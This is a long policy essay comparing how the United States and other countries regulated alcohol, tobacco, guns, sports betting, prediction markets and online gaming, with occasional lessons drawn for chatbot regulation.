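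There is good evidence that the drinking age of 21 saves lives, even though many teenagers still drink. In 2009 the economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin compared Americans just under 21 with those just over it and found that the death rate jumps by about 9% when people turn 21, mostly because of car crashes and other deaths linked to drinking. Levine and Reinarman write that people generally obey alcohol rules, but they call minimum-age laws the obvious exception.

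The campaign left adult drinkers and brewers mostly alone, but police and courts became much tougher on drunk driving, which the law can punish separately from drinking. A smoker in an office can't smoke without affecting colleagues, so protecting bystanders meant restricting smoking itself.

### Why alcohol gets gentler treatment than tobacco

Alcohol kills about 178,000 Americans a year, as Mosbergen (2026) reports in *Americans Are (Still) Drinking Less than Ever Before*, and cigarettes kill about 480,000, according to R Street's *Sin Taxes in the United States*. Since about 54% of adults drink and about 9% smoke, that is roughly one death a year for every 800 drinkers and one for every 50 smokers. The smoking figure overstates the risk to current smokers, because many of the dead had already quit or never smoked, but the gap is still very large.

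Cigarettes used exactly as intended kill about half of long-term smokers. Alcohol companies can say that their product is safe in moderation and blame the harm on misuse. Hawkins (2018), in *Why do we treat alcohol and the alcohol industry so differently*, suggests that this is the main difference between the two industries and that the others rest on it. Repeal strengthened this difference. Alcoholics Anonymous, founded in 1935, separated compulsive drinkers from normal ones, which, as Blocker points out, made drinking look harmless for everybody else. Chatbot companies could similarly argue that their products harm only people who are already unwell.

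The two industries differ less in structure. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. In *Reassessing policy paradigms*, Hawkins, Holden and colleagues (2018) put tobacco at about 2,750 on average in Europe and beer at 800 to 1,300 in most European markets. They expect large companies in concentrated industries to have more political influence, yet tobacco is both more concentrated and more tightly regulated.

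In *Why Are Tobacco and Alcohol Control Policies So Different?* (2022), the economist Zhihao Yu uses a model of bargaining between industry and government to argue that the policies could have diverged because the two industries were concentrated to different degrees, and that government campaigns against smoking then kept the policies different. His earlier paper, *Why Take on the Tobacco Industry* (2003), argues that such campaigns leave the industry worse off if it does not bargain, so it accepts tougher rules and may still keep giving money to politicians. His account of the campaigns is plausible, but concentration seems a weaker explanation for the United States, where two brewers sell about half the beer and the rules are still mild.

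Hawkins and colleagues found that the tobacco and alcohol industries use very similar political tactics. Both lobby, fund friendly research and try to make the science look unsettled. But lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents, and nobody has a comparable collection from brewers or distillers. A global treaty now directs governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry, while alcohol companies still take part in making policy. In Africa, they drafted nearly identical alcohol policies for four governments. Hawkins and colleagues do not claim to explain how the two regimes arose, but the lack of alcohol industry documents probably matters a good deal, because the tobacco documents destroyed the cigarette companies' credibility.

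### Drinking and official advice in 2026

Americans have started to drink less without any new ban or tax. In July 2026, 54% of adults told the polling company Gallup that they drink, the same as in 2025 and the lowest share since it began asking in 1939 (Saad, 2026, *Americans' Drinking Remains at Record Low*). The share was 62% in 2023. About half of adults now think that one or two drinks a day is bad for health, up from 27% in 2001 (Ocampo, 2026, *Americans are drinking at a record low*).

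Federal advice became vaguer over the same period. For decades it had told men to stop at two drinks a day and women at one. The January 2026 guidelines replaced both limits with advice to drink less "for better overall health". The alcohol industry largely welcomed the change (BeverageDaily, *US drinking guidelines revamped in dramatic shift*, 2026). A study commissioned by the Biden administration to inform the guidelines had found that health risks rise with just one drink a day. The Trump administration left out the findings after the industry and a congressional committee objected (Ungar and Swenson, *A government-commissioned study found drinking risks. US guidelines didn't feature its findings*, 2026). The administration denies sidelining the research.

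The fall in drinking may not save many lives soon. The alcohol researcher Thomas Babor told Mosbergen that the people giving up alcohol may mostly be lighter, health-conscious drinkers who find it easier to change. Deaths from causes due entirely to alcohol, such as alcoholic liver disease, reached 46,756 in 2024, about 50% more than ten years earlier, according to KFF's *New Federal Guidelines for Alcohol Use* (2026). The share of underage drinkers who binge did not change between 2021 and 2025.

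## Why are guns shielded in the United States and restricted in Australia?

Cigarettes and alcohol do different kinds of harm, so it is hard to tell how much politics explains the difference in their regulation. Guns allow a cleaner comparison, because the same rifle does the same damage in Texas and in Tasmania. An Australian buyer needs a licence, must register the gun, and must give the police an acceptable reason for owning it, which can't be self-defense. In many American states, an adult can buy the rifle from a private seller without a background check.

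Guns killed 46,728 Americans in 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That is about 14 in every 100,000 people, compared with around 1 in Australia. Roughly 27,300 of the American deaths were suicides and 17,900 were homicides. The total fell to about 44,000 in 2024. Since 2020 guns have killed more Americans aged 1 to 17 than any disease or other kind of injury. If harm decided how strictly a country treats a product, the United States would have tighter gun rules than Australia, although loose rules are probably one reason the American death rate is so high.

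American guns are not normalized, since dealers need a federal licence and may not sell to minors, and guns carry an excise tax of 10 or 11%. But makers face almost no rules on design. Congress has barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating guns, although it can recall toy ones. Makers are also largely protected from lawsuits, and that protection began as a reaction to the lawsuits against tobacco companies.

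### The city lawsuits

New Orleans sued the gun industry on 30 October 1998, about three weeks before the states signed their big settlement with tobacco companies. Within a year, nearly 30 cities and counties had done the same. In *City Lawsuits Against the Gun Industry*, Siebel (1999), one of the lawyers helping the cities, wrote, "Guns have become the next tobacco."

The suits followed two models. New Orleans brought a design-defect claim, arguing that makers could have fitted guns with locks that let only the owner fire them. Chicago challenged how makers sold guns. It argued that they supplied suburban shops knowing that many of the guns would end up with criminals in the city. The city called this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that unreasonably endangers public health or safety.

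States had led the lawsuits against the tobacco industry, but cities led those against the gun industry because rural voters had a strong hold on state legislatures (Salon, 1999). The cities may not have expected to win in court. Analysts at the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency suggested that the cities hoped to bring enough suits to force the industry to negotiate.

That worked once, in March 2000, when Smith & Wesson, the country's largest handgun maker, agreed with the Clinton administration to add locks, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and stop supplying careless dealers. Gun owners boycotted the company, which smokers never did when cigarette companies settled lawsuits. Smith & Wesson's sales collapsed, and its British parent sold it the next year for $15 million.

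Other makers held out, and they had a better defense than the cigarette companies did. The harm usually came from a criminal's use of the gun, and judges were reluctant to hold the maker responsible for that. By June 2005 courts had dismissed most of the suits, according to the Buffalo News' *Gun war fought in courts* (2005). State legislators also helped the gun makers. Louisiana passed a law against the New Orleans suit in April 1999, and the state's highest court threw the case out two years later, according to *Taxpayer Funded Reckless Lawsuits* (2005) by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the main gun owners' organization, the National Rifle Association. More than 20 states eventually passed such laws, according to Annenberg Classroom's *New Orleans Files Suit Against Gun Makers*.

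### The 2005 Act

Congress finished the job in October 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The vote was 65–31 in the Senate and 283–144 in the House, according to Gun Owners of America's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act 101*. The Act bars civil suits against gun makers, dealers and their trade associations over harm that results from the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun. It applies to cities and states as well as to victims, and it ordered courts to dismiss pending cases at once. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), leaves room for six kinds of action:

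1. Victims can sue someone whom a court has convicted of supplying a gun knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug crime.
2. They can sue a seller who gave a gun to a person likely to misuse it, or whose breach of a safety law counts as negligence.
3. They can sue a maker or seller who knowingly broke a state or federal statute on selling or marketing guns, if the violation caused the harm.
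4. Buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty.
5. Injured people can sue over a defect in design or manufacture, unless the shot came from a deliberate act that was a crime.
6. The US Attorney General can enforce the federal gun statutes.

The fifth exception gives little help to claims like the one New Orleans brought, because it excludes criminal shootings, and owner-only locks are meant to stop thieves and other people who shouldn't have the gun. In 2009 the Illinois Supreme Court applied this limit to the case of a 13-year-old who had taken the magazine out of his father's pistol, thought the gun was empty, and killed a friend. The friend's family argued that a safer design would have stopped the gun from firing without its magazine. The court ruled that the shooting was a criminal act, so the Act barred the claim.

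Senator Larry Craig, who sponsored the bill, insisted that it gave nobody a legal shield. Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that it gave the gun industry an immunity no other American industry had. She overstated this, since Section 230 had protected websites since 1996, but her description was more accurate than his. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) recounts that an earlier version would have let victims sue over gross negligence, but the final one did not. Opponents also doubted that the industry needed protection, because it had been involved in only 57 of about 10 million tort suits over ten years. AI companies may get a similar shield if some of their supporters in government succeed.

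Lawyers have since focused mostly on the third exception. After a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, families sued Remington, which made his rifle. They argued that its advertisements promoted the rifle for waging war and so broke the state's law against unfair trade practices. Connecticut's highest court let the case go ahead in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022.

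Federal appeals courts had rejected suits based on general nuisance laws, so New York wrote a nuisance law specifically for the gun industry in 2021. It requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep their guns out of illegal hands. A federal appeals court ruled in July 2025 that the 2005 Act does not preempt the New York law (ABA Journal, *2nd Circuit decision upholding New York's gun liability law is 'massive victory'*), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal in June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Justices Won't Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law*, 2026). Courthouse News lists six other states with similar laws. Gun makers' allies in Congress have responded with a draft Senate bill, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), that would tighten the 2005 Act and again make courts dismiss pending suits.

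The Supreme Court first interpreted the Act in June 2025, in Mexico's suit against American gun companies. Mexico's government estimates that smugglers bring in about 200,000 guns a year from the United States. It argued that the third exception applied because the companies aided and abetted illegal sales to traffickers. All nine justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the makers know it. But she reasoned that a company aids a crime only if it takes part and wants the crime to succeed, as Howe explains in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*. Mexico had not named the dealers, and the makers sell to wholesalers, not directly to dealers.

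Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, by a scholar who had signed a brief for Mexico, points out that a company that actively helps traffickers can still lose in court. But proof of that help is usually in the company's own files, which a plaintiff normally sees only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case. The tobacco lawsuits depended on such documents.

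### The Second Amendment came later

The timing of America's gun laws doesn't fit well with the common view that the Constitution explains them. The Supreme Court first struck down a gun law under the Second Amendment in 2008. By then Congress had already let a ten-year ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" expire in 2004 and passed the 2005 Act.

In District of Columbia v. Heller (2008), the Supreme Court overturned Washington's handgun ban by five votes to four, holding for the first time that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a gun at home for self-defense, whether or not the person serves in a militia. The majority added that many limits were still presumably lawful, such as bans on gun ownership by felons and conditions on commercial sales. New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen (2022) extended the right beyond the home. By six votes to three,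 the Court struck down a New York rule that required people to show a special need before carrying a concealed handgun. It also told judges to stop weighing a law's benefits against its burdens and instead require the government to show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

Rules aimed at modern problems have trouble passing this test, although in 2024 the Court applied it more loosely and let the government disarm people subject to domestic violence orders. The rulings make the lenient treatment of guns much harder to undo, though they did not create it. Congress can't repeal Heller with an ordinary vote, as it could the 2005 Act.

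### The limit on research money

In 1993, a CDC-funded study found that keeping a gun at home was associated with a nearly threefold higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association (NRA) then campaigned to close the CDC's injury center. In 1996, Congress kept the center open but barred it from using its money to "advocate or promote gun control", and cut $2.6 million from its budget, exactly what it had spent on gun research the year before. The rule, called the Dickey Amendment, did not ban gun research, but officials stopped funding nearly all of it because nobody knew which findings would count as advocacy. David Stark and Nigam Shah calculated in 2017 that gun violence research received 1.6% of the federal funding that would be expected from the number of deaths. Congress began funding gun research again in 2020, at $25 million a year.

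The shortage of gun research probably mattered less than campaigners think, because nobody doubted that guns kill, whereas scientists had to prove that cigarettes do. It did leave a lack of good evidence about which gun laws save lives. A similar limit on chatbot research would do more damage, because people still dispute whether chatbots cause harm.

### How a minority wins

A majority of Americans favor stricter gun laws in most polls from recent years, and close to nine in ten support background checks on all buyers. Yet in April 2013, four months after Sandy Hook, a Senate proposal to extend checks to gun shows and online sales got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed.

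The usual explanation is that opponents of gun control care more about the issue than supporters do. In 2017 the Pew Research Center found that 21% of gun owners had contacted a public official about gun policy, compared with 12% of other adults. Politicians seem to respond to this. Because senators serve staggered six-year terms, the economist Laurent Bouton and his colleagues could compare those close to re-election with those years away from it. Democratic senators were more likely to vote against gun control as their own elections approached. If they had been following the majority, they would have become less likely to. The Anti-Saloon League had relied on the same kind of single-issue voter to get Prohibition passed.

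To explain why gun owners care so much, the political scientist Matthew Lacombe compared editorials in the NRA's magazine, going back to the 1930s, with letters about guns in major newspapers. For decades the editorials described gun owners as a distinct kind of person, law-abiding and patriotic, under threat from politicians and the press. Letter writers who opposed gun control came to describe themselves in the same terms. Lacombe concludes that the NRA's main asset was this shared identity rather than its donations. Recent events support him, since gun control advanced little in the early 2020s even as the NRA went through a failed bankruptcy and a corruption trial. Most smokers wish they had never started, and they never organized to defend smoking in the same way.

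The intensity of gun-rights supporters doesn't explain everything. Majority support for stricter gun laws is softer than polls suggest. In 2016, for example, Maine's voters rejected wider background checks by about 52% to 48%. The Senate also gives rural states far more weight than their share of the population would. And opponents of stricter laws sometimes lose, as in 2022, when Congress tightened checks on buyers under 21 after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

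### Australia's 1996 agreement

Australia had an intense gun lobby too. In 1987, after two mass shootings in Melbourne, the premier of New South Wales, Barrie Unsworth, tried to tighten gun laws. He failed to get the other states to join him, predicted that reform would not happen until there was a massacre in Tasmania, and lost the next election. On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, in Tasmania.

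Twelve days later the federal government and all the states agreed on the National Firearms Agreement. It banned most people from owning semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns. It also required universal registration, a waiting period and a genuine reason for owning a gun. The government then bought back about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the country's total, and paid for them with a small one-year rise in an income tax levy.

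Australia has no constitutional right to bear arms, which made these restrictions legally possible. But the politics were also unusual. The federal government can control gun imports but has little power over ownership, so the prime minister, John Howard, needed the states' cooperation and threatened a referendum to take the power from them. Howard was a conservative who had just won a huge majority, and his rural coalition partners backed him against the wishes of many of their own voters. Gun owners had no major party to turn to, and some went to One Nation, a new populist party that won 11 seats in Queensland's parliament in 1998.

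Britain and New Zealand acted just as quickly and also had no constitutional obstacle. Britain banned nearly all handguns in 1997, after a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane. New Zealand's parliament voted 119–1 in April 2019 to ban most semi-automatic weapons, less than a month after a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch.

### Did the Australian laws save lives?

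Gun deaths in Australia fell after the 1996 gun laws, but they were already falling, and researchers disagree about how much the laws contributed. In a 2010 paper, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared states and found that gun suicides fell most where people had handed in the most guns. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, and they found no sign that people switched to other methods. Their estimate for homicides was similar in size but much less certain.

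Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran, who both had ties to shooting organizations, projected the trend from before the laws forward and found no detectable effect on gun homicides. Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi, who searched the data for a sudden break, also found little. The small numbers weaken these results as evidence against the laws, because Australia had fewer than 100 gun homicides in a typical year and a real effect could easily go undetected. But Simon Chapman, a public health researcher who supports the laws, reported with colleagues in 2016 that suicides and homicides without guns had also fallen faster after 1996, so they could not credit the laws with the decline in gun deaths.

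Mass shootings are the campaigners' best argument. In the 18 years before the agreement, Chapman counted 13 in which at least five victims were killed, and the next came in 2018. There is a good case that the laws reduced gun suicides and a plausible one that they reduced mass shootings, but an effect on ordinary homicides is unproven.

### After Bondi

On 14 December 2025 a father and son attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. The father legally owned six guns. Within days New South Wales limited most licence holders to four guns and made gun club membership compulsory (NSW Government, *Tighter gun laws, reforms to bolster community safety pass NSW Parliament*, 2025). Farmers may own ten, and Nicholas (2026) reported in *Farmers with 'reason' exempt from post-Bondi gun caps* that they can own more if their business needs it. Both houses of the federal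 parliament passed a law creating a national buyback on the same day, 20 January 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Bill 2026*, 2026).

The states are far less united than they were in 1996. Queensland, Victoria and the Northern Territory declined to take part, Tasmania set up its own scheme, and South Australia refused to change its laws, the Nationals' leader said in The Queenslander's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026). Part of the reason is money. Howard's levy paid for the guns in 1996, but the states now have to cover half the cost, and the national plan stalled partly over who would pay, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Party politics has also changed, with a Labor government now asking conservative states to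 cooperate.

Only New South Wales and the small Australian Capital Territory have joined the national buyback. The New South Wales buyback opened on 2 November 2026 and could take in up to 274,000 guns, about a quarter of those registered in the state, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*. Owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The slow start may mean little, because only six police stations were accepting guns in November, with 34 more due to start in December, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026). The state's opposition supported tougher laws right after the attack but now promises to freeze the buyback if it wins the March 2027 election.

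## How did sports betting go from crime to phone app?

In 2018 only Nevada had full legal sports betting, but by 2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed it. Each state decided separately, and residents of states that kept their bans soon began betting in neighbouring states. Australia's states had avoided this problem with guns by tightening their laws together in 1996, so buyers could not get round the rules by driving across a border. The American states that allow sports betting restrict it by requiring companies to have a licence and pay a special tax, and most set the minimum age at 21. But a bet that used to require a trip to Las Vegas or an illegal bookmaker now takes a few seconds on a phone.

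### The 1992 law and New Jersey's challenge

Most states banned sports betting long before Congress got involved, and the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 kept those bans in place. The Act barred states from licensing or authorizing sports betting, without making betting a federal crime, and exempted four states that already allowed some form of it, according to Justia's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). The professional leagues supported the Act because they feared that gamblers would bribe players.

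Congress also gave New Jersey one year to set up sports betting in its casinos. The state missed the deadline and took 20 years to act, according to SCOTUSblog. By then Atlantic City's casinos were losing customers to new ones in Pennsylvania. New Jersey's voters approved sports betting in 2011, and legislators passed a law in 2012. The college sports association and the four biggest professional leagues sued and won. In 2014 New Jersey tried again by repealing its bans on sports betting at casinos and racetracks without licensing anybody. The lower courts ruled that the repeal amounted to authorizing sports betting.

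On 14 May 2018 the Supreme Court sided with New Jersey in Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that Congress can regulate people and companies but can't give orders to state legislatures, and that forbidding a state to repeal a ban is such an order. Seven justices agreed on that point, and six voted to strike down the whole Act.

The ruling let states legalize sports betting, but it did not establish a right to bet, unlike Heller, which recognized a right to own a gun. Congress could still have banned sports betting directly, and any state could have kept its own ban. Betting spread because states chose to legalize it. The ruling may also matter for chatbots, because a federal act that only forbade states to regulate AI could face the same objection.

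### Why the other states followed

Delaware took its first bets three weeks after the ruling, and by the end of 2018 seven states had joined Nevada. DraftKings and FanDuel, which ran fantasy sports contests, already had millions of customers on their phones and lobbyists in many state capitals. The leagues dropped their opposition and began selling sponsorships to betting companies.

The main argument for legalization in state legislatures was tax revenue, and it grew stronger each time a neighboring state legalized betting. Betting apps check where a customer is, not where she lives, so someone from a state with a ban can cross the border, place a bet and go home. The neighboring state taxes the bet, while she and her home state are left with any unpaid debts.

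*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses card-spending data and credit reports to compare counties before and after sports betting was legalized. It separately examines counties within 15 miles of a state where betting was legal.

| Estimated change after legalization | County in a legal state | County just across the border |
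|---|---|---|
| Betting spending per person, per quarter | +$46 | +$7 |
| Share of people at least 90 days late on a debt | +0.31 points | +0.18 points |
| Betting tax for the home state | Yes | None |

Before legalization, betting spending averaged only about $2.50 per person per quarter. On these figures, people in a county that bans betting but borders a state where it is legal now spend about $9. If their own state legalized betting, they would spend about $48, and the state could tax all of it. The share of people seriously behind on their debts would rise by only another 0.13 points, because the rest of the harm has already happened. Keeping the ban therefore looks worse to the state than legalizing, even if every state would be better off with no legal betting anywhere.

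The 0.18 estimate is weak because it is too imprecise to rule out zero and oddly large given how little cross-border betting there is. Goss and Mangrum suggest it may be this large because residents of legal states have more access to helplines and other support. If the true figure is much lower, harm is a much weaker reason to give up a ban, although the lost tax revenue is still a reason.

In their simulation, Missouri had the most to gain per additional person in debt trouble, because its two largest urban areas border states where betting is legal. Missouri's voters narrowly approved sports betting in November 2024, after DraftKings and FanDuel spent roughly $40 million on the campaign. Most Californians live near the coast, far from any state with legal betting, and California's voters rejected two betting measures in 2022. Geography was only part of the reason, because Native American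 tribes with casinos also spent heavily against the measure that would have allowed online betting statewide.

### What New York earns

New York allowed betting apps in January 2022. Before then, residents could cross into New Jersey to bet, and some cycled onto the George Washington Bridge to do so. The state now takes 51% of what betting companies keep after paying winners, one of the highest rates in the country.

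When New Yorkers bet $100, the betting companies pay back about $91 and keep about $9, and the state takes roughly $4.60 of that $9. In 2024 New Yorkers bet about $22.6 billion. The companies kept about $2.06 billion, and the state collected about $1.05 billion of that, most of it for schools. The law sets aside $6 million a year for treating problem gambling.

The billion dollars New York collects in betting taxes is less than half a percent of its budget, a much smaller share than the 30% or so of federal revenue that liquor taxes supplied before Prohibition. But a legislator who wanted to ban betting again would still have to replace that money. In 2025 Illinois, New Jersey, Maryland and Louisiana all raised their taxes on betting companies. Higher taxes may discourage the companies from advertising, but they also mean that states would lose more revenue if people bet less. The tobacco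 settlement likewise gave states income that would fall if people smoked less.

### What betting did to household finances

Because states legalized betting at different times, economists can compare households in states that had just legalized it with similar households in states that hadn't yet. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2026) made this comparison using bank and card records from 230,000 households, about 8% of which ever bet.

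Baker and colleagues found that each dollar of betting reduced net investment, such as money put into shares, by about a dollar, though another version of the estimate is about two dollars. Households did not cut back on other gambling or entertainment to pay for their bets. Those with the least savings ran up credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often. Fortune reported that betting rose by $1,100 a year per household in states that legalized it, but that is the average only among households that bet.

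Betting a dollar instead of investing it is costly because a dollar bet in New York returns about 91 cents on average, while stocks have usually gained value over time. Semafor reported in July 2026 that a sizable share of bettors nonetheless regard betting as an investment strategy.

In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio used credit reports for about 7 million people. They estimated that average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after a state allowed any kind of sports betting, and by about 12 points when a state that already had in-person betting added online betting. Bankruptcies, unpaid card bills and debts sent to collectors also rose. According to Front Office Sports, their 2024 draft estimated that the likelihood of bankruptcy rose by up to 25–30% after about four years, a figure campaigners often quote.

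The 12-point estimate is hard to believe at face value because it averages in people who never bet. If 8% of people bet and nobody else's credit score changed, the average bettor would have to lose about 150 points, roughly as many as after a bankruptcy. The comparison also depends on a small group of states, since only eight had betting counters and no apps, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Goss and Mangrum found a fall of about one point and no consistent effect on bankruptcies.

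The studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Goss and Mangrum's estimate may be the most useful. They estimate that legalization led about 3% of people to start betting and put 0.3% of people into serious arrears. If the harm fell only on new bettors, roughly one in ten of them may have fallen behind because of legalization. The effect was concentrated among people under 40 and was still growing three years after legalization.

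These studies can't count the bets that people used to place in cash with illegal bookmakers, so they may overstate how much new betting legalization caused. Many states also legalized betting during the pandemic, when government payments and loan relief changed household finances in ways that are hard to separate from the effects of legalization. The data also don't measure people's enjoyment of betting, which is the main argument for allowing it.

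### Second thoughts in America and Britain

Americans have become less comfortable with sports betting. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 43% of adults thought legal sports betting was bad for society, up from 34% in 2022. Lehman (2026) points out in *The Case for Prohibiting Vice* that polls now show majorities in favor of strict regulation of online betting and a ban on betting on college sports. Yet 63% of Americans call gambling morally acceptable, and about half of American men have a betting account. Lehman, who wants much tighter limits on vice, doubts that evidence of harm will be enough, because he thinks such evidence has only slowed the spread of vices since the 1960s.

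The SAFE Bet Act, a bill in Congress, would ban betting advertisements during live games and limit customers to five deposits a day. Its sponsors introduced it in 2024 and 2025, but it has not become law.

Britain legalized earlier and has since tightened some of its rules. A 2005 act opened the way to television advertising and a large online industry. Customers could also stake £100 every 20 seconds on roulette machines in betting shops, and in 2018 the government decided to cut that limit to £2, but not until October 2019. The sports minister, Tracey Crouch, resigned over the delay, and the cut took effect in April 2019. The Treasury made up the lost revenue by raising the tax on online casinos, so the state came to depend more on them for income.

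In 2025 Britain extended stake limits to online slot machines, but not to sports bets. The limit is £5 a spin for people 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24. Extra protection for young adults could also appeal to people writing chatbot rules.

Most British limits on betting advertising are voluntary. Since 2019 betting companies have agreed not to advertise during live sport before 9 p.m., and Premier League clubs agreed to remove gambling sponsors from the front of their shirts starting in the 2026–27 season. Sponsors can still appear on sleeves and around the pitch. The tobacco evidence suggests that partial limits like these will do little.

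### Prediction markets

American states are now losing control of sports betting to companies that say they don't offer it. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket let people trade contracts on future events. A contract might pay $1 if a certain team wins on Sunday. Someone who buys it for 60 cents gains 40 cents if the team wins and loses the 60 cents if it doesn't. The other side of the trade is usually another customer rather than a bookmaker.

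For the customer, a Kalshi sports contract is almost exactly a bet. Sports account for more than 85% of the bets on Kalshi, which accepts customers at 18, according to *Kalshi’s fight over sports betting is hurtling towards the Supreme Court* (Roberts, 2026). Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps, a kind of financial contract that only the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can regulate. If the courts agree, federal law would override state gambling law. Kalshi would then need no state licence, would pay no state betting tax, and could take bets from people in Utah and California, where sports betting is illegal.

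Monthly trading on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $2 billion in early 2025 to nearly $50 billion in June 2026, Semafor reported. Goss and Mangrum estimate that Americans bet just over $150 billion with legal sportsbooks in all of 2024. Trading volume and bets aren't quite the same, because people can resell a contract, but prediction markets have clearly become a large rival to sportsbooks.

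Federal appeals courts disagree about whether states can enforce their gambling laws against prediction markets. In April 2026 one court sided with Kalshi against New Jersey, and in August another sided with Nevada's regulators (ABC News, *Why is New Jersey taking the legal battle over prediction markets*, 2026). In September a third ruled unanimously for Ohio and Tennessee (Tupikova, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*, 2026). New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to decide. Thirty-nine states support its request, as does the National Football League, which had sued New Jersey to stop sports betting a decade earlier (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*).

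The federal government has taken the companies' side. In October 2026 the CFTC sued Utah to stop it enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah charged the company and its two founders with felonies (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). The agency also proposed rules that would treat a contract on a game as a swap, but not a sportsbook bet on the same game (VitalLaw, *CFTC*). On 4 December it approved a final rule about which event contracts are in the public interest (Newsroom America 2026, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*).

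In 2018 states won the power to decide whether to allow sports betting because the federal law against it gave orders to states instead of regulating bettors and bookmakers. They may now lose much of that power because a federal law about financial contracts could cover sports bets. A companion chatbot could similarly escape strict rules if a court or agency put it in a more lightly regulated category.

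### India's ban

In August 2025 India's parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act in two days, and the president signed it the next day. The Act closed a large legal industry by banning online games played for money, whether they depend on skill or chance. It also bans advertising for these games and bank payments to them. Operators risk up to three years in prison, but players face no penalty. Dream11, a fantasy cricket company that sponsored the national team, stopped its paid contests at once.

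The government blamed the games for addiction, ruined families and suicides, and said that criminals used them to launder money. It estimated that 450 million people lost about 200 billion rupees ($2.3 billion) a year. That is an average of about $5 each, so either the estimate of players is too high or a small share of them lost most of the money. Losses were probably concentrated either way, since most gambling companies earn most of their money from a minority of heavy customers.

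The industry said it paid about the same amount, 200 billion rupees, in taxes each year. That is roughly half a percent of the central government's tax receipts, close to betting's share of New York's budget. Dependence on revenue therefore can't by itself explain why New York keeps betting and India closed its industry. A national ban did remove the pressure that wore down the American states, because no Indian state could stay open and collect the tax. The law also passed so quickly that companies and their customers had almost no time to organize.

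The industry's legal position was also weaker than it seemed. Indian law has long treated gambling as disreputable, and the companies relied on court rulings that games such as rummy and fantasy cricket were games of skill. In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld bans in the states of Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, and in October it refused to reconsider, according to *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions* (Tupikova, 2026).

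Also in May, the court upheld a 28% tax on online gaming and demands for more than 1.5 trillion rupees in back taxes (webindia123's *Online gaming firms move Supreme Court seeking review of verdict* (2026)). India charged the tax on the money players put in, so it was far heavier than New York's 51% tax on what companies keep, which comes to less than 5% of the amount bet. The lawyers Somani and Kothari warn in *Supreme Court on Online Gaming* that the back taxes threaten the industry's survival, so the companies might fail even if they win the right to reopen.

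Companies are still challenging the 2025 Act itself, arguing that it violates their right to do business and that the constitution leaves gambling to the states. The Supreme Court agreed in August 2026 to hear the case (Mitic 2026, *Supreme Court Reviews India Online Gaming Law Cases*). The ruling on Tamil Nadu and Karnataka may help both sides, because it weakens the argument about skill but confirms that states can act on their own.

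Evasion is harder to judge, because there is no reliable count of how many of Dream11's former customers moved to foreign betting sites and how many stopped. Those sites already had many Indian customers before the ban and had largely ignored Indian law. By January 2026 the government said it had blocked more than 7,800 illegal betting and gambling sites, but a blocked site can reappear under a new address within hours. A petitioner has asked the Supreme Court to make the government act against betting platforms, which suggests that they were still easy to reach a year after the Act.

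## Why was social media left alone for two decades, and what changed?

Prediction markets may escape state gambling law because a federal law about finance happens to cover them. Social media companies were similarly lucky to be protected by a law that was already eight years old when Facebook launched in 2004. For most of the next two decades, an American social media company needed no licence, paid no special tax and faced almost no rules on design. Users it harmed could almost never sue it, so it had more legal protection than a coffee seller.

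### The 1996 shield

In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for a defamatory message that one of its users had posted. Four years earlier another court had found a rival, CompuServe, not liable in a similar case. The rulings differed because Prodigy screened messages to keep its boards family-friendly and CompuServe didn't, so companies had a legal incentive not to screen what users posted.

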